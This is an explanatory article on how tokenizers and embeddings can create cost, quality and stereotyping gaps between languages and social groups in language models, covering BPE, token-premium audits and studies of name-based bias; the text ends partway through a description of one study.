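# Fairer Tokenizers and Embeddings, and Whether They Keep Social Bias out of Language Models

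## How text becomes tokens and vectors, and three kinds of bias

Language models, which run chatbots, translation services and much of modern search, are programs that predict how a text continues. They compute with numbers, so two components first convert the text. The tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary, where each token is a word, part of a word or a single byte. The input embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, which is a row of numbers. Developers derive both components from large collections of human writing, so both can treat people unequally. A tokenizer may need far more tokens for a sentence in Yorùbá than for its English translation, and the vector for "nurse" may lie closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers have proposed giving small languages more room in the vocabulary, removing gender from vectors, and adding training text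 with the pronouns swapped. How well these remedies keep social bias out of a finished model depends a good deal on what counts as bias and where in the process it entered.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the unfinished sentence "The nurse thanked Oluwaseun because", a tokenizer whose vocabulary comes mostly from English text will probably keep "nurse" and "because" whole but split "Oluwaseun", a Yorùbá given name, into several pieces, perhaps "Ol", "uw", "ase" and "un". The exact split varies between tokenizers. With this split, the five words become eight tokens. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the model receives those eight whole numbers.

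The input embedding layer is a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary, and token number 4,000 simply gets row 4,000. This is pure look-up, so "nurse" gets the same row in every sentence. The rows then pass through a stack of further layers. In each layer the model updates the vector of every token with information from the tokens around it (in a chatbot, the tokens before it), so that by the end the vector at "because" carries traces of the nurse, the thanking and the name. These later vectors are the hidden states. From the last one, h, the model computes a score for every token t in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

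P(next token is t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σᵥ exp(uᵥ · h)

Here uₜ is the output vector for token t, the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add them up", and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The tokens "he", "she" and "they" all get some probability. The sentence doesn't specify either person's gender, so a much higher probability for one pronoun must come from what the model learned elsewhere. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Every token takes computing time, which is why many providers bill by the token.

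### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A vocabulary of whole words has no entry for words its makers did not foresee, a problem that affects names most. A vocabulary of single letters covers every word but turns text into very long sequences. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, compromised between the two by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. BPE starts with every word as a string of characters. It counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Pairs never cross a word boundary, and the developer has to choose only the number of merges.

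The program that Sennrich and colleagues printed with the method comes with a toy corpus of four words: "newest" six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. A dot marks the end of a word. In the first round "e" stands before "s" nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and no pair does better. (Two others tie with it, and the program takes the one it met first.) Ten rounds go like this:

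| Round | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

"Newest" and "low" are now single tokens. "Widest" still takes three (wi, d, est·), and "lower", the rarest, takes four (low, e, r, ·). To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and replays the merges in the same order. "Lowest", which never occurs in the corpus, becomes two tokens, low and est·, because its parts are common. If the corpus also contained a foreign word that occurred once and shared no letter pairs with the other four, that word would still take one token per letter after ten rounds. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues,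 2025) argues that in real multilingual corpora, counting pairs over the whole corpus favors the languages with the most text.

Many tokenizers now start from bytes, units of computer storage with 256 possible values, instead of characters. This lets them encode any text, but some scripts need more bytes per character than others. Gubler (2026) notes in *Tokka-Bench* that a plain English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Hindi character two or three, and a Chinese character three or four. A tokenizer therefore has to learn merges just to represent a Hindi letter as a single token.

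Two other methods are common. WordPiece, which *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) adopted from Japanese and Korean speech recognition, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, but it picks the pair whose count is highest relative to the counts of its two parts. (On the toy corpus it would join "i" and "d" first, since neither letter ever occurs without the other.) Unigram, which Kudo introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018), starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and repeatedly discards the pieces whose removal least reduces the probability of the corpus. Kudo found that BPE and Unigram gave nearly equal translation quality when each sentence had one fixed segmentation. The choice between them may not matter much in itself for fairness between languages, since Unigram also optimizes over the whole corpus and Foroutan and colleagues direct their objection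 at both.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits text. The toy corpus has 28 tokens for 16 words, a fertility of 1.75. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, give the minimum as 1, which a tokenizer reaches when its vocabulary contains every word in the text. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) reports that a larger vocabulary lowers fertility, although English-only tokenizers gained little on English text beyond about 33,000 entries. Vocabularies have grown from 50,257 entries in GPT-2 (2019) to 262,145 in Gemma 3 (2025), but total size is a poor guide to how many tokens any one language uses. Gubler found that Kimi K2, with 163,842 entries, used about 42,000 different tokens on a two-megabyte sample of Chinese. Gemma 3 used only 5.3% of its much larger vocabulary per language, averaged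 over many languages.

Fertility is a poor measure for comparing languages, which matters for fairness, because what counts as a "word" varies between them. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) counts words between spaces for most languages but single characters for Chinese. Gubler counts characters for Thai too, and gets a fertility of 0.37 for Gemma 3, well under the supposed minimum. Fertility is still good for comparing two tokenizers on one language. A better measure for comparing languages is the token premium, the number of tokens one language needs for a text divided by the number another needs for its translation.

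### Vectors and the company words keep

"A word is characterized by the company it keeps", the linguist John Rupert Firth proposed in 1957, and methods for learning vectors rest on that idea. In one version of word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov's team released in 2013, the program moves through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the neighboring words a little better. "Nurse" and "doctor" share neighbors such as "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors drift in the same direction. GloVe, a method from Stanford, gets a similar result from a table of how often words occur near each other. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

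cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The learning procedure has no means of separating a fact about the world from a habit of writers. If "nurse" often stands near "hospital" and often near "she", both leave the same kind of mark on the vector.

"Embedding" can refer to several different things, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Word2vec and GloVe produce static word embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. The word "club" therefore has the same vector in "golf club" and "club sandwich", and that vector blends the two meanings.

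The input embedding layer of a language model is also a fixed table, but its rows belong to tokens, so "Oluwaseun" in the example above has rows only for its pieces. Developers also train the table together with all the later layers, solely to predict text. The model's representation of "nurse" is therefore spread across all its layers, and an association that is weak in the table may still arise in later layers.

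A hidden state depends on the sentence. After several layers, the vector for "club" will differ between a sentence about golf and one about lunch, and the vector for "nurse" can reflect a "Mr." two words earlier. Hidden states are therefore harder to audit than an embedding table, because "nurse" no longer has a single vector to inspect.

A text-embedding model turns a whole text, such as a search query or a résumé, into one vector, often by averaging hidden states. Its developers train it to place related texts close together, so a search engine can rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. A skewed vector can do harm even when the system generates no text, for instance by moving an applicant's résumé down the list.

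### Cost, quality and stereotyping

People who call a tokenizer or an embedding biased may mean any of three outcomes, with different victims and probably different cures.

A cost gap exists when one group's text takes more tokens than another's for the same content, so that group pays more, waits longer and can fit less into the model at once. *Inherited Weights* (2026) used a parallel text in 31 languages to measure token premiums, the number of tokens each language needs relative to a reference language. With o200k, an OpenAI tokenizer, the premium was 1.69 for Bengali and 3.14 for Yorùbá. At a fixed price per token, a Yorùbá speaker would pay a little over three times as much as a speaker of the reference language to have a model read the same document. A rise in token counts is not by itself a cost gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Language Equality has a Price*,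 the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens than that of earlier Claude models for the same text. If that increase were the same for every language, it would change what people pay but not the ratio between languages.

A quality gap is a difference in how accurately the model handles a group's language, names or pronouns. *The Token Tax* (2026) tested ten language models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that higher fertility went with lower accuracy for every model and in every subject. This correlation is hard to interpret because the languages a tokenizer splits into the most pieces are often those with the least training text, and either problem could lower accuracy. Rust and colleagues had earlier separated the two causes in an older generation of models. They trained new single-language models on the same data, once with a tokenizer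 made for that language and once with the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, a Google model whose 119,547 tokens cover 104 languages. The choice of tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of training data. So some of the quality gap does seem to come from tokenization, at least in models of that type.

Stereotyping means linking a group to traits or roles without support in the text at hand. A model does this when it completes "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than "he". Word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles did it too, yielding the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Favoring "she" for a nurse is a guess about an individual based on a group, even if most nurses are women and a model that predicts text well should reflect that. Such a guess can change the meaning of a translation. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system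 translating into English has to choose between them, and it will turn a male nurse into a woman if it picks the more likely pronoun.

There is no strong reason to expect these outcomes to change together. If a developer gives Yorùbá enough vocabulary to halve its token count, the bill for a Yorùbá text halves too. The model's answers may or may not improve, because they also depend on how much Yorùbá it saw in training. The new vocabulary also doesn't change how often "nurse" appears next to "she" in the training text. Similarly, removing gender from the vector for "nurse" doesn't reduce the number of tokens in any text.

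Measures of stereotyping come in two kinds. An intrinsic metric works on the vectors themselves, for instance

cos(nurse, she) − cos(nurse, he)

which is positive when "nurse" lies closer to "she". An extrinsic metric works on what a finished system does, such as how often a résumé filter passes equally qualified men and women. Intrinsic metrics are cheap, and researchers can compute them before any application exists. They matter only so far as the vectors steer what the application does, and that needs evidence of its own. Tokenizer research has the same problem: Gubler reports only measures of the tokenizer itself and has not tested whether they predict how well a model performs.

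### Where bias can enter

Building a tokenizer starts with choosing its training corpus, which determines which languages' letter pairs are merged into tokens. According to Foroutan and colleagues, developers commonly give this corpus the same mix of languages as the model's training text, so a language with little text also gets few tokens.

Vocabulary size determines how far down the ranking the merges go. In the toy corpus, "widest" would have become one token after two more rounds, and "lower" after five. A smaller choice, easy to overlook, is the rule for splitting text before counting starts. Most tokenizers split at spaces, but some languages are written without them.

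Giving each language a fair share of the corpus would not make tokenization equal across languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers covering 97 languages. Token premiums still varied widely after the researchers controlled for dataset size, dataset content and vocabulary size. Part of the gap must therefore come from how tokenization algorithms interact with particular languages and scripts.

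Developers then train the model on text, which shapes the input embedding layer and every layer above it. This text is the most obvious way for stereotypes to enter the model. Later, developers tune the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which can dampen a stereotype or add one that the raters share. The tokenizer normally stays the same during this tuning. A remedy applied early, such as a change to the vectors in the input table, has to survive every later step, including more training on text that contains the old associations.

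### "Tokenization bias" in the statistical sense

Some papers on removing "tokenization bias" have nothing to do with social groups. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) studies an error in next-token probabilities that arises when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token.

Their example is a language with two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens: A, B and AA. After an A, the next letter is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, so whenever two As come together it uses the token AA. The single token A therefore appears in the training data only where a B follows. A perfectly trained model given the prompt "A" will predict B with certainty, although the true probability is 40%. More training data cannot help, because the model has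 learned its tokenized data correctly.

The same thing happens with real text. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the words "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002, because "processing" had always been a single token in training. English speakers rarely run into this, because tokenizers split at spaces and a prompt that ends with a whole word normally ends on a token boundary. In Chinese, which has no spaces, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. When the researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied its beginning, cut off at one of these boundaries, accuracy dropped by 60% to 95% across Chinese, German and computer code. The statistical error has no social content, but it can still add to a quality gap between languages.

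Tokenization bias can be corrected exactly without retraining the model. The method in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that could cover the prompt. This recovers the model's prediction for the next byte, and it improved results by 18% on tests where the model fills a gap in a program. "Unbiased" here means faithful to the probabilities the model has learned over plain text. If the model has learned that "she" follows "nurse" far more often than "he" does, the corrected predictions will reproduce that preference exactly.

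Terms in this area are unsettled. Xu and colleagues call the error the partial token problem, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls it the prompt boundary problem. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) regard it as a misuse of the tokenizer and reserve "tokenisation bias" for the effect of a word having its own token. To estimate that effect, they compared words that had just made it into a vocabulary with words that had just missed the cutoff, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Having its own token made a word about 2.7 times as probable in a model with 850 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and up to 17 times as probable in small models. The experiment was not about social groups either, but its result bears on any name or pronoun too rare to have its own token.

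## How many tokens different languages need

Researchers compare how many tokens different languages need by giving a tokenizer the same content in each language and counting the tokens. Audits use parallel texts, which are translations of one original, because separately written texts differ in content and length. An Amharic news site and an English one, for example, would have different token counts even with a perfectly fair tokenizer. The most popular parallel text is FLORES-200, for which human translators put 3,001 sentences, averaging 21 words each, into 200 languages, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Some audits use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Bible instead.

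Translations are an imperfect control. The FLORES sentences come from English-language websites, and a translator may need several words for something that takes one word in English. This probably raises the token counts of other languages slightly, but it can't explain a gap of several hundred percent.

### Token premiums and the Gini coefficient

For a language L, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) computes the token premium over English as

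P(L) = Σᵢ T(xᵢ in L) / Σᵢ T(xᵢ in English)

where T is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th sentence of the parallel text. A premium of 1 means that L costs the same as English.

*The Tokenizer Tax*, a September 2026 study by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), compares languages using a single example sentence. CLEAR is an interdisciplinary group that works to improve how AI systems represent underrepresented languages, according to LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026). Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026) quotes the sentence: "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak." It takes 13 tokens in English, as many as it has words and punctuation marks, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. The premiums over English are therefore 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic.

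A premium compares two languages. For inequality across a whole set of languages, researchers borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²c̄)

Here cᵢ is the token count of language i, n is the number of languages and c̄ is the average count. The coefficient is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens, and it approaches 1 when one language among many needs nearly all the tokens. For CLEAR's sentence the counts are 13, 26 and 78, with an average of 39. The three pairs of counts differ by 13, 52 and 65, which add up to 130. The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 260 / (2 × 9 × 39) ≈ 0.37.

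A developer can lower this coefficient without helping anyone. If the English sentence took 26 tokens instead of 13, the coefficient would fall to 0.27, even though the Malayalam and Amharic sentences would need as many tokens as before. It therefore makes sense to report the total number of tokens too, as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) does for six public tokenizers on 204 FLORES languages. The coefficient also gives every language the same weight, regardless of how many people speak it.

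Premiums have a similar weakness. Suppose one tokenizer needs 100 tokens for an English text and 200 for its Hindi translation, while another needs 150 and 240. The second has the lower premium (1.6 against 2) but needs more tokens for the Hindi text. To account for this, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* also divides every count by a fixed baseline, the English count from GPT-4o's tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* corrects for a different problem: some older tokenizers replace any character they lack with a single "unknown" token, so a script they cannot represent at all seems to need few tokens.

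### What the audits found

The first large audits appeared in 2023. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) found that the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared the price and quality of OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages. Speakers of many of these languages paid more and got worse results, and they tended to live in regions where people could least afford the service.

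The gap has since narrowed a lot for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* gives these premiums over English, where Hinglish is a mixture of Hindi and English that people usually write in Latin letters:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Hindi | Marathi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.28 |

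Amharic has gained much less. In *Inherited Weights* its premium reaches 10 with older tokenizers and is still 6.8 with the newest commercial one in the comparison, close to the 6 in CLEAR's example. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the CLEAR study, reports a 17-fold spread in token counts across 200 languages for the worst model. Among the 20 most common languages on the internet, the language that needed the most tokens took between 1.5 and 5 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, presumably depending on the model.

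Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, so many audits leave those models out, but customers can still see how many tokens they are billed for. Silfverström (2026) used these counts in *The Nordic token tax*, a study for Klang, a software company he co-founded. He sent 3,000 sentences in five languages through twelve of the newest models from nine laboratories. Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish cost more than English on all twelve. Swedish cost 32% to 68% more, and Finnish cost up to twice as much as English. The cost gap therefore also affects rich countries with plenty of text online, though it is far smaller there.

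A published premium depends on the kind of text as well as the tokenizer and the language, so small differences between audits probably don't mean much. For Yorùbá with GPT-4o's tokenizer, *Inherited Weights* reports a premium of 3.14 on the Declaration of Human Rights, while *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 2.37 on technical tutoring material. The premium may be lower for the technical text because it keeps English terms or because writers leave out some tone marks.

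### Why some languages need more

A language's script, the structure of its words and its share of the text used to build the vocabulary all affect its token count. These factors tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Amharic, for instance, has little text online, a script of its own and long words.

A language's share of the corpus matters because BPE adds the most frequent pairs first. *Beyond English* (2025) reports that English made up 92.6% of the training data for GPT-3 (2020), and Malayalam 0.00165%. At that ratio of more than 50,000 to one, hardly any Malayalam pair would be frequent enough to enter a vocabulary built from the same mixture. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria also named scarce digital text as one cause of the gap in a Marketplace interview.

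The Hindi figures in the table are good evidence for this cause, because the language and script stayed the same between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and only the vocabulary changed. The vocabulary doubled in size, but size alone does not explain the improvement, since Qwen2.5 has about 50% more entries than GPT-4 and does hardly better on Hindi. The improvement must have come from the particular entries OpenAI added.

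*The African Language Tax* (2026) measures 11 tokenizers, ten of which split Yorùbá words into more pieces than Hausa words. GPT-4o's, for example, averages 2.26 tokens per word for Yorùbá and 1.65 for Hausa. The exception is the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, which averages 1.69 for Yorùbá and 1.91 for Hausa. BLOOM's developers included Yorùbá in its training text but left out Hausa. Both languages use Latin letters, so the reversal very likely comes from this difference in training text.

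A language can also benefit from text in other languages. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, does well in CLEAR's study even though Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, lists no Asturian. IT之家 attributes this to Asturian's Latin script and to related languages in the data, such as Italian. *Inherited Weights* found the same kind of effect with a vocabulary built from Portuguese. That vocabulary lowered the premium for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South relative to every global tokenizer tested, by about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, which are unrelated to Portuguese.

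When a byte-based tokenizer has no merges for a script, it falls back on single bytes, so the worst case depends on how many bytes each character takes. The Amharic greeting "ሰላም" has three characters of three bytes each and could take nine tokens, while "hello" takes one. An English word with its space averages about six bytes and takes about 1.2 tokens, so one English token covers about five bytes. If a translation has about as many characters as the English original, at three bytes each, and the tokenizer has no merges for them, it needs about 3 × 5 = 15 times as many tokens. Petrov and colleagues found the same premium for Shan, although the exact match is partly luck, since translations also differ in their number of characters.

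*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares 45 scripts and reports a much higher maximum, 31.7 times the Latin baseline for Limbu, a script of Nepal and northeastern India. The median is 8.6 times the baseline. By the calculation above, a ratio as high as Limbu's would require the Limbu text to have about twice as many characters as the English. Limbu is also among 12 scripts for which the study found no Wikipedia paragraphs to check the result against, so the number is doubtful. In the study, scripts that empires used for administration, such as Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic, need fewer tokens. Those scripts also have the most text online, and the tokenizer depends only on the text.

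These byte counts are for UTF-8, the encoding that most tokenizers start from. UTF-16, another standard, uses two bytes for each English or Hindi letter. So the difference in byte counts between scripts comes partly from how engineers chose to store text.

Word structure has a less obvious effect. The premium of any language is the product of two ratios:

P(L) = (tokens per word in L / tokens per word in English) × (words in L / words in English)

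Languages that build long words do badly on the first ratio and well on the second. Finnish "talossani" means "in my house", so a tokenizer can split it into three tokens and still match English. Comparing single words also skews Silfverström's example, in which "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary and Swedish "mötet" is two. "Mötet" means "the meeting", because Swedish attaches the article to the noun, and "the meeting" is also two tokens in English. His totals for whole sentences don't have this problem.

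With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yorùbá words take an average of 2.26 tokens and English words take 1.22, a ratio of 1.85. Both published premiums for Yorùbá are higher than 1.85, which suggests that it also needs more words than English for the same content. Yorùbá uses the Latin alphabet, but some of its letters take several bytes. For example, "ọ" with a low-tone mark can take five.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, used eight FLORES languages to test whether some languages need more tokens because they have more information to encode. A production tokenizer needed up to 8.9 times as many tokens for Indian scripts as for English, but by their estimate the information in the sentences differed by less than 6%. They then built a code suited to each script from only 1,012 sentences. It removed a median of 64% of the excess tokens, which suggests that most of the gap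 in their sample is avoidable.

Some of the gap in token counts may remain even when every language gets its own tokenizer. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* found that, among single-language tokenizers, vocabulary size and the rule for splitting text before merging both affect how many extra tokens a language needs for the same content. When text is split at spaces, as is usual, a language written with many short words needs at least one token per word.

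### What a vocabulary reveals about its corpus

BPE adds frequent strings to the vocabulary, so a published vocabulary partly reveals the corpus it was built from, even if the developer kept that corpus secret. Within days of GPT-4o's release in May 2024, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. *MIT Technology Review* reported that only three were phrases for everyday conversation and the rest were related to gambling or pornography. The longest was an advertisement for free Japanese porn videos.

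Chinese is written without spaces, so a slogan that spammers have pasted onto enough web pages can merge into a single token. This would not happen to an English slogan, because the tokenizer splits text at spaces and keeps the words separate.

Zhang and colleagues later examined the vocabularies of GPT-4o and 23 other models in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). They trained a language model to label suspicious tokens, using search results for each token as extra evidence. OpenAI's vocabulary was the worst, and more than 23% of its tokens longer than two Chinese characters referred to pornography or online gambling. The researchers also estimated that about 0.5% of the pages in GPT-4o's training data had to do with one Japanese adult film actress. They based this on the position of such tokens in the vocabulary, which roughly follows frequency.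 The estimate is less certain than the count, because a developer may build the vocabulary from one set of pages and train the model on a cleaner one. In that case, the spam tokens almost never appear in training, and the model may respond to them with nonsense.

The order of the merges also contains information about ordinary text. Each merge joined the most frequent pair at that step, which limits what the mixture of languages can have been. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues wrote these limits as a system of inequalities and solved it to estimate the mixture. They estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, much more than for OpenAI's earlier tokenizers, which fits the fall in the Hindi premium.

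Spam tokens take up places in the vocabulary that ordinary Chinese words could have had, so Chinese text needs slightly more tokens. These tokens reflect what spammers published. The model's associations depend on its later training, so the tokens are not evidence that it links Chinese people with pornography or gambling.

### What a sixfold premium costs

A user might give a model a document and get an answer about it, once in English and once in a language with a premium of 6. In this example, input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) is 128,000 tokens.

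| | English | Premium of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 10,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
| Answer | 1,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Price | $0.03 | $0.18 |
| Time to write the answer | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Content that fits in the window, in English words | about 105,000 | about 17,500 |

The price is the easiest of these to change. A provider could shrink the price gap by charging by the character or discounting expensive languages, though the other two would stay the same. In practice, the total bill often rises less than sixfold, because instructions a developer has written in English cost the same for every user.

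Estimates of the delay vary because attention, the part of the computation that compares every token with the others, grows with the square of the text's length. Six times as many tokens therefore require 36 times as much attention work. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru likewise square their figure of 8.9 to estimate up to 79 times as much computation, and *The Token Tax* applies the square to all of training, including its financial cost and carbon emissions. This looks too pessimistic for texts of moderate length, where most of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) timed models on FLORES text with windows of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3's tokenizer produced 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu as one made only for Telugu, and a model with 30 billion parameters took 1.73 times as long, compared with the 2.6 times that squaring would give. In very long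 documents, attention makes up more of the work, so the delay is greater.

The loss of context may be the most serious effect, since paying more does not fix it. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* calculates that even Bengali's modest premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o reduces a window of 128,000 tokens to the equivalent of 82,000. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) found that the window of one small older model has room for 1,528 words in Latin script but only 91 in Kannada. Pratyush Choudhury, co-founder of the Indian venture fund Activate AI, gives the example of an AI tutor, which has to remember a student's past mistakes and the explanations already given. If that history fills the window, the teaching gets worse.

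### Token counts and the quality of answers

Choudhury's example describes how a cost gap can become a quality gap, but checking whether this has happened requires testing models on questions with known answers, because token counts don't measure quality. *The Token Tax* ran such tests, but the link it found between high fertility and low accuracy was statistically significant in only about half of the combinations of model and subject. Ahia and colleagues found high prices and poor results together, but a lack of training text could explain both.

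The fall in Hindi's premium from 4.78 to 1.57 is a real saving for Hindi speakers, whatever caused it. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o's tokenizer makes it answer Hindi questions more accurately than GPT-4, since OpenAI also changed the model and its training text. These audits are even less able to detect stereotyping, because a token count does not depend on what the model predicts. To find out whether the splitting itself harms languages, or the dialects and names within them, researchers have to change how a tokenizer splits the text and hold everything else constant.

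## Whether splitting words causes unequal treatment

Language models tend to do worse on words that their tokenizers split into several tokens. The splitting may be the cause, but tokenizers mostly split rare words, and a model would do worse on those anyway because they appear less often in its training data. A correlation between splitting and unequal treatment is therefore weak evidence that splitting is the cause.

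Frequency is a confounder here: it affects both the number of tokens and the model's performance, and so makes the two move together. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of questions about common names correctly and 50% of questions about rare names, no matter how many tokens a name has. The tokenizer keeps most of the common names whole and splits most of the rare ones:

| | Whole names | Split names |
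|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 names, 80% correct | 10 names, 80% correct |
| Rare | 10 names, 50% correct | 90 names, 50% correct |
| All | 77% correct | 53% correct |

Overall, the model scores 24 points higher on whole names than on split ones, even though splitting has no effect and the difference disappears within each row. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers have to compare equally frequent words or change how the words are split. *The Token Tax* did neither, and it acknowledges that its link between high fertility (many tokens per word) and low accuracy in African languages probably reflects the amount of training text as well as tokenization.

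Token counts also differ between social groups within one language. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked up nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register in 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names had their own token in all 12. Among the more common names they could confidently assign to a group, 65% of White men's names had their own token in at least one tokenizer, compared with only 12% of Black women's names.

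After controlling for a name's length and its number of bearers in Florida, the odds of having a token were still 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and less than half as high for Black or Hispanic names as for White ones. A tokenizer has no information about who bears a name, so the remaining differences probably come from the text it was built on, where men and White people may appear more often than their share of Florida's voters would suggest. Outsiders can't count how often a name occurs in most models' training text, so this frequency is hard to control for.

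### Names with the same number of tokens

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of a name's token count from the effect of the race and gender it suggests. They sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), by gender, and by whether the tokenizer of Google's BERT model split them into one, two or three tokens. Each of the 24 resulting groups had 30 names, except the two groups of Asian names with three tokens, which had 7 and 19.

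An and Rudinger put the names into multiple-choice questions from Social IQa, a test of social common sense. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to pick the best description of Kai. The right answer is "a believing person", and a wrong one is "a cynical person". The answer should stay the same if Kai is renamed Nichelle or Nancy. An and Rudinger generated many new wrong answers for 50 such questions, 4.8 million combinations in all, and recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words for each name. For "Nichelle", 5,457 of the wrong answers contained the word "violent", and the model chose 183 of these, or about 3%. They calculated this rate for 736 words for every name.

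They then checked whether the lists differed between any two groups of names. For each group they averaged the lists of three random names, and they assigned every name to the group whose average was closer. If the model treats both groups alike, this procedure should be right about half the time.

The procedure was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names even when every name had one token, so token counts cannot explain that difference. It could also separate Black women's names with one token from those with three, and race and gender cannot explain this difference. In a rare exception, it could not distinguish Asian men's names from Asian women's names when all had one token. Results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Facebook's variant of BERT, were similar but weaker.

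Near-perfect separation need not mean a large or harmful difference. Small but consistent differences across 736 words are enough to tell two groups apart, and the measure does not show which group is worse off. A more serious problem is that An and Rudinger did not hold name frequency fixed in the main experiment. When they counted 608 of the names in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the one-token names were more frequent on average. The difference between one-token and three-token names may therefore be a difference between common and rare names.

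An and Rudinger also tried counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy, adding copies of training texts with group words swapped. They copied the Social IQa questions they had used to train BERT for this task and replaced the names so that every group and every token count appeared equally often. The training set grew sixteenfold, but the groups remained clearly separable. This suggests that BERT had learned most of the differences earlier, during its general training on books and Wikipedia. They left open whether swapping names in that earlier text would work better.

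Nayeem and Rafiei came closer to holding frequency fixed. They formed 200 pairs of names, with both names in a pair from the same race and gender group and with similar lengths and numbers of bearers. One name in each pair was a single token in three current open models, and the other took two or three tokens. They put the names into descriptions of people applying for a fellowship, a job or a loan, or seeing a doctor. At a middle layer, before the model produced an answer, they measured how much probability it gave to suitable adjectives such as "excellent" or "promising".

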